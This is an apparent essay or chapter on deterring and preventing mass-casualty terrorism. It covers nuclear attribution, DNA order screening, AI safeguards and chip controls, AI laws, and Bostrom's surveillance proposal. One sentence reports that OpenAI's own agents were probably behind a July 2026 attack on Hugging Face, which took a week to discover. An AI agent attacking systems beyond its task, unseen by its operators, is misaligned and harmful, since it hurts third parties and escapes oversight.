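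The victim would have to find the group's sponsor as well as the group itself. Lieber and Press argue in a Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, that this would be easy. They reason that a government would trust a nuclear attack only to a group it had worked with for years, and that most groups have only one or two sponsors. Of the countries that sponsored terrorism, they thought only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The list of suspects has grown since then, but it is still short. The United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017, and by mid-2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade.

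If investigators have a 97 per cent chance of identifying the group and a 90 per cent chance of then identifying its sponsor, and the victim would then retaliate 80 per cent of the time, the sponsor faces about a 70 per cent chance of retaliation. Only the 97 per cent figure comes from Lieber and Press. If retaliation would do the sponsor 1,000 units of harm, it would have to value the attack at about 700 units, and few governments could want an attack that much.

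But the 97 per cent comes from attacks with ordinary weapons, and many of the attackers wanted the credit. A government trying to hide its role would be more careful. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) describes the prospects for deterring anonymous attacks through attribution as uncertain. Lieber and Press reply that investigators rely mainly on intercepted calls, informants and routine police work rather than laboratory analysis of a bomb's material, and that a nuclear attack would set off an unprecedented search. They are probably right that a rational leader wouldn't risk his country in the hope of staying hidden. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, recalls a similar judgement from the 1960s, when Americans worried that communists backed by Beijing might smuggle a bomb into the United States but concluded that China was unlikely to risk the retaliation.

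A government might also lose nuclear material it never meant to give away. Leah points out that Lieber and Press assume the source would be a state, not an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers theft a much more realistic route to nuclear terrorism than a deliberate gift. In 2013 the world had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and one crude bomb would need a tiny fraction of it.

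Governments could threaten to hold a country responsible for any material stolen from it. This would give the country a reason to guard its material better, but it might also discourage its government from reporting a theft while there was still time to find the thieves.

### Why disease and software are harder to trace

A disease outbreak may begin weeks before doctors notice it, and they may at first think it natural. Nearly seven years after Covid-19 appeared, scientists and governments still disagree about whether it came from animals or a laboratory accident. Genetic analysis can identify a strain, but several laboratories may hold the same one. After the 2001 anthrax letters, investigators knew almost at once that a crime had taken place, but they still needed seven years to settle on a suspect. The letters killed fewer than ten people, so they would not count towards the 97 per cent.

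Cyberattackers can hide by working through computers in other countries and imitating other groups. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its makers had planted clues pointing to North Korea, but in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Governments took eight months to publicly blame Russia for the NotPetya attack. A delay like that may not matter much when the culprit is a state, which can't move, but a small group could scatter in that time.

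Even the people who run AI agents may not know when their agents have carried out an attack. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Keeping uranium and plutonium out of reach

Where threats of punishment fail, governments can still rely on denial. Denial is relatively easy for nuclear weapons, because producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes a large industrial plant.

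The hardest test came when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all had long-range nuclear weapons on their territory, and many guards and scientists were going unpaid. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to pay to secure and dismantle a recent enemy's weapons. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their warheads to Russia. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted enough weapons uranium for about 20,000 warheads and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations.

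No terrorist is known to have obtained a bomb from the Soviet stocks, but luck helped. In 1992 an engineer stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow. The police found it by chance when they arrested him with neighbours who had stolen batteries. Russia ended most of its cooperation with the United States on nuclear security after their relations collapsed in 2014, although both countries still had reason to fear theft.

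A. Q. Khan's network was a worse failure. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a company involved in enriching uranium, and he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He became a national hero for his part in the country's bomb programme, then sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies in several countries. Libya also received a weapon design. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Historians dispute how much the government knew about the sales. Khan's customers were states, which other states could threaten, but his sales show how much weapons technology one trusted insider with a business network can spread.

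Partly in response to Khan's sales, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It obliges every country to ban non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to protect sensitive materials, and to control exports and borders. This filled a gap in earlier treaties, which mostly restricted governments themselves. A UN committee monitors compliance, but it has no inspectors and can't punish a government that does nothing. Poor countries may lack the trained staff to enforce the laws they pass. *Atoms for Terror?* (2013) argues that a country's vulnerability to nuclear and radiological terrorism grows with the size of its nuclear programme, so larger programmes need more protection.

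### Screening orders for DNA

Biological weapons do not require a distinctive facility like a uranium enrichment plant. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and thousands of ordinary laboratories handle dangerous organisms. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no system of inspections. Governments negotiated one during the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. The Soviet Union had already hidden a large weapons programme while it was a member of the convention. Even good inspections of governments would probably miss a few people working in a rented room.

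DNA suppliers are a more practical place to intervene, because many laboratories buy synthetic DNA rather than make it. A supplier can check whether an order resembles part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible companies, including his own, already do this voluntarily. But a company that skips the checks saves money and may win an order that a careful competitor refused. Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

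The United States has moved slowly on nucleic acid screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces official advice back to 2010, when it was voluntary. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government decided in April 2024 that scientists it funded must buy only from suppliers that followed its screening rules. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace these rules within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff complained in a letter (2026) that it was unclear whether a new version existed.

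The replacement came on 5 November 2026. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, says that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from approved suppliers, which have to verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to enforce the rules, would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought some of its wording too vague.

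The policy also leaves out anyone who doesn't receive federal money, presumably including most terrorists. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will find it simpler to screen every customer. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should close the gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in January, would do so. It would direct the commerce secretary to require screening from suppliers generally, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

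American law can't bind suppliers elsewhere, but Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out a biosecurity funder's goal for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen and each has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then fails 72 per cent of the time. But if he knows which companies don't screen, he never fails at this stage. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep bad actors from learning which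 suppliers might let an order through. High coverage protects much less without that secrecy, and it doesn't remove the need to reach the last few companies.

### Safeguards, chips and laws for AI

AI developers can control access to their own systems. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections, including programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous biological material. It also limited how quickly data can leave its computers, which makes the model harder to steal. Companies can also check who their customers are and reserve risky abilities for researchers they know. However, these measures do not constrain a model that anybody can download, and a person refused by one company can try another.

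Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI, because few companies can make them and training a leading model requires a great many. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments track these chips as they track nuclear material, and that the chips include features that would stop them from working if smuggled. This could make it very hard for a terrorist group to train a leading model of its own. It would do less to stop the group from running an existing model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one and many companies rent them out. Those companies would also have to check who their customers are.

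Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. The law exempts some freely available models from its other duties, but these duties apply to all of the most capable models.

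California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own plan. The law largely lets each company decide how strict its plan is, so a weak plan is legal. A published plan is still better than a private promise, because the public can compare it with what the company does.

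### Why rivals might cooperate against terrorists

The strictest safeguards in one country achieve little if attackers can use a model from another. Chan notes that American and Chinese companies run most of the world's best AI models, and he proposes three forms of cooperation:

- The two countries would agree on common limits for what models may do in cyber, chemical and biological work, so that attackers couldn't simply choose the less restrictive country.
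- They would share information about people who had tried to misuse AI, including what they asked for and how they behaved.
- They would set up emergency lines, so that a group that disguised its attack as the other country's work would be less likely to start a war.

Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to Chan's collection, argues for cooperation because both governments would be targets and neither would have to slow its own AI development. He compares the task to nuclear non-proliferation. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons even though they had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. That effort relied on controlling materials, making governments regulate their own companies, and a shared belief that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng doubts that the same approach would transfer easily to AI,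 which is cheap, commercial and easy to copy. He thinks an agreement between two countries would have to grow into a wider one through the United Nations.

Sharing information about suspects would probably be the hardest part. Each government would risk revealing how it gathers intelligence, and would have to trust the other's judgment about who is a terrorist. For example, China named the exiled Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa as a terrorist in 2003, but in 2018 Interpol withdrew the notice seeking his arrest. Common limits on biological advice raise fewer such problems. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, recommends beginning with small technical steps like these. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, doubts any such steps will be enough while the major powers use the same technologies against each other. The two governments could start with the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi announced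 in September 2026.

### Bostrom's stronger remedy

Bostrom thinks that no combination of limited measures could protect the world from every possible invention. Secrecy and bans on materials would fail against a weapon like the household bomb he imagines. Deterrence would fail against what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would use such a weapon even if they were certain to be caught. He suggests that halving the number of these people might cut the risk from easily used weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, because with some weapons a single willing person could cause the catastrophe.

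His general remedy is preventive policing so effective that the authorities could stop anyone who began to prepare a mass killing. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of global GDP in total.

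Preventive policing would require every country to take part, so Bostrom pairs it with a world authority strong enough to compel governments that refused and to stop states from using weapons of mass destruction. Together, these would end the semi-anarchic default condition. He notes that a single dominant superpower could, in theory, fill this role.

Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people. Suppose one person in a million is planning an attack, or about 8,000 people worldwide. If the system caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people. Officers would have to sort through roughly a thousand innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To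 reach even that ratio, the system could wrongly flag at most about one innocent person in 10,000.

The same system would be extremely useful to a tyrant, because a government that can detect any secret plan for mass murder can also detect plans for a strike, an escape or a revolution. If a tyrant took control of a world authority, no country would be left outside it to offer refuge or show that people could live differently. If the resulting dictatorship became permanent, a system meant to prevent catastrophe would have caused an existential one.

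Bostrom acknowledges this danger. He points out that a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. A state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could activate. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a harsher one built in a panic. It might, but it might equally help a frightened government build the harsher system faster.

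Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks surveillance could also create more of the people it is meant to stop. He argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family and her faith in humanity. A fictional character is weak evidence, but persecution plausibly makes some people hate the world.

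Ćirković would prefer to map possible technologies in advance, find the dangerous ones and steer research away from them. This would avoid watching everybody, but it requires predicting inventions, and a good map of dangerous technologies would also help an attacker.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see data showing such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can kill no more people now than 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Recent history gives them some support. One of the deadliest attacks by a single person this century, which killed 192 people on the subway in Daegu, South Korea, in 2003, was a fire started with flammable liquid and a lighter.

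This is a good answer to the claim that the danger has been rising steadily, but a weaker one to Bostrom's worry about a sudden discovery, which might not be predictable from past data. The post also predates the AI systems that might supply missing skills.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". For any extreme scenario that calls for more government, somebody can imagine an equally extreme one in which that government is itself the disaster. Such unlikely possibilities are very hard to weigh against each other.

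Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He says he has found one reason for stronger policing and global governance, which other considerations might outweigh. He advises starting with narrower steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of key equipment and more protection for whistleblowers. These steps can do some good even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, and it would be much harder to build a dictatorship out of them.

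### Protection that doesn't depend on the attacker

Some measures reduce the harm from an attack even if no one can identify the attacker. They also work against accidents and natural disasters, so they are worth having even if the sceptics about terrorism are right. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes on the new DNA rules, calls screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

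A small reduction in the spread of a contagious disease can make a large difference because infections multiply. Suppose each infected person infects three others. One case then leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round. If cleaner indoor air and masks halve the spread, so that each person infects 1.5 others, the tenth round has about 58 new cases. If they cut it by 70 per cent, each person infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. Ventilation, filters and certain ultraviolet lamps can reduce the amount of live virus in the air. They work before doctors know which disease they are facing, though they do much less against diseases that spread by touch or through food.

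Vaccines take longer. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine that December. CEPI, an international coalition of vaccine funders, wants to cut the delay for a new disease to 100 days. Even 100 days would be slow for a disease that spread as fast as Covid-19, so early detection and cleaner air also matter.

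Software can be easier to protect, because a company can send a repair to millions of computers within hours, but the repair helps only the people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a repair for a weakness in Windows. Two months later, malicious software called WannaCry used that weakness to spread to about 150 countries, and British hospitals that had not updated their computers had to cancel thousands of appointments. Another malicious program, NotPetya, used the same weakness the following month.
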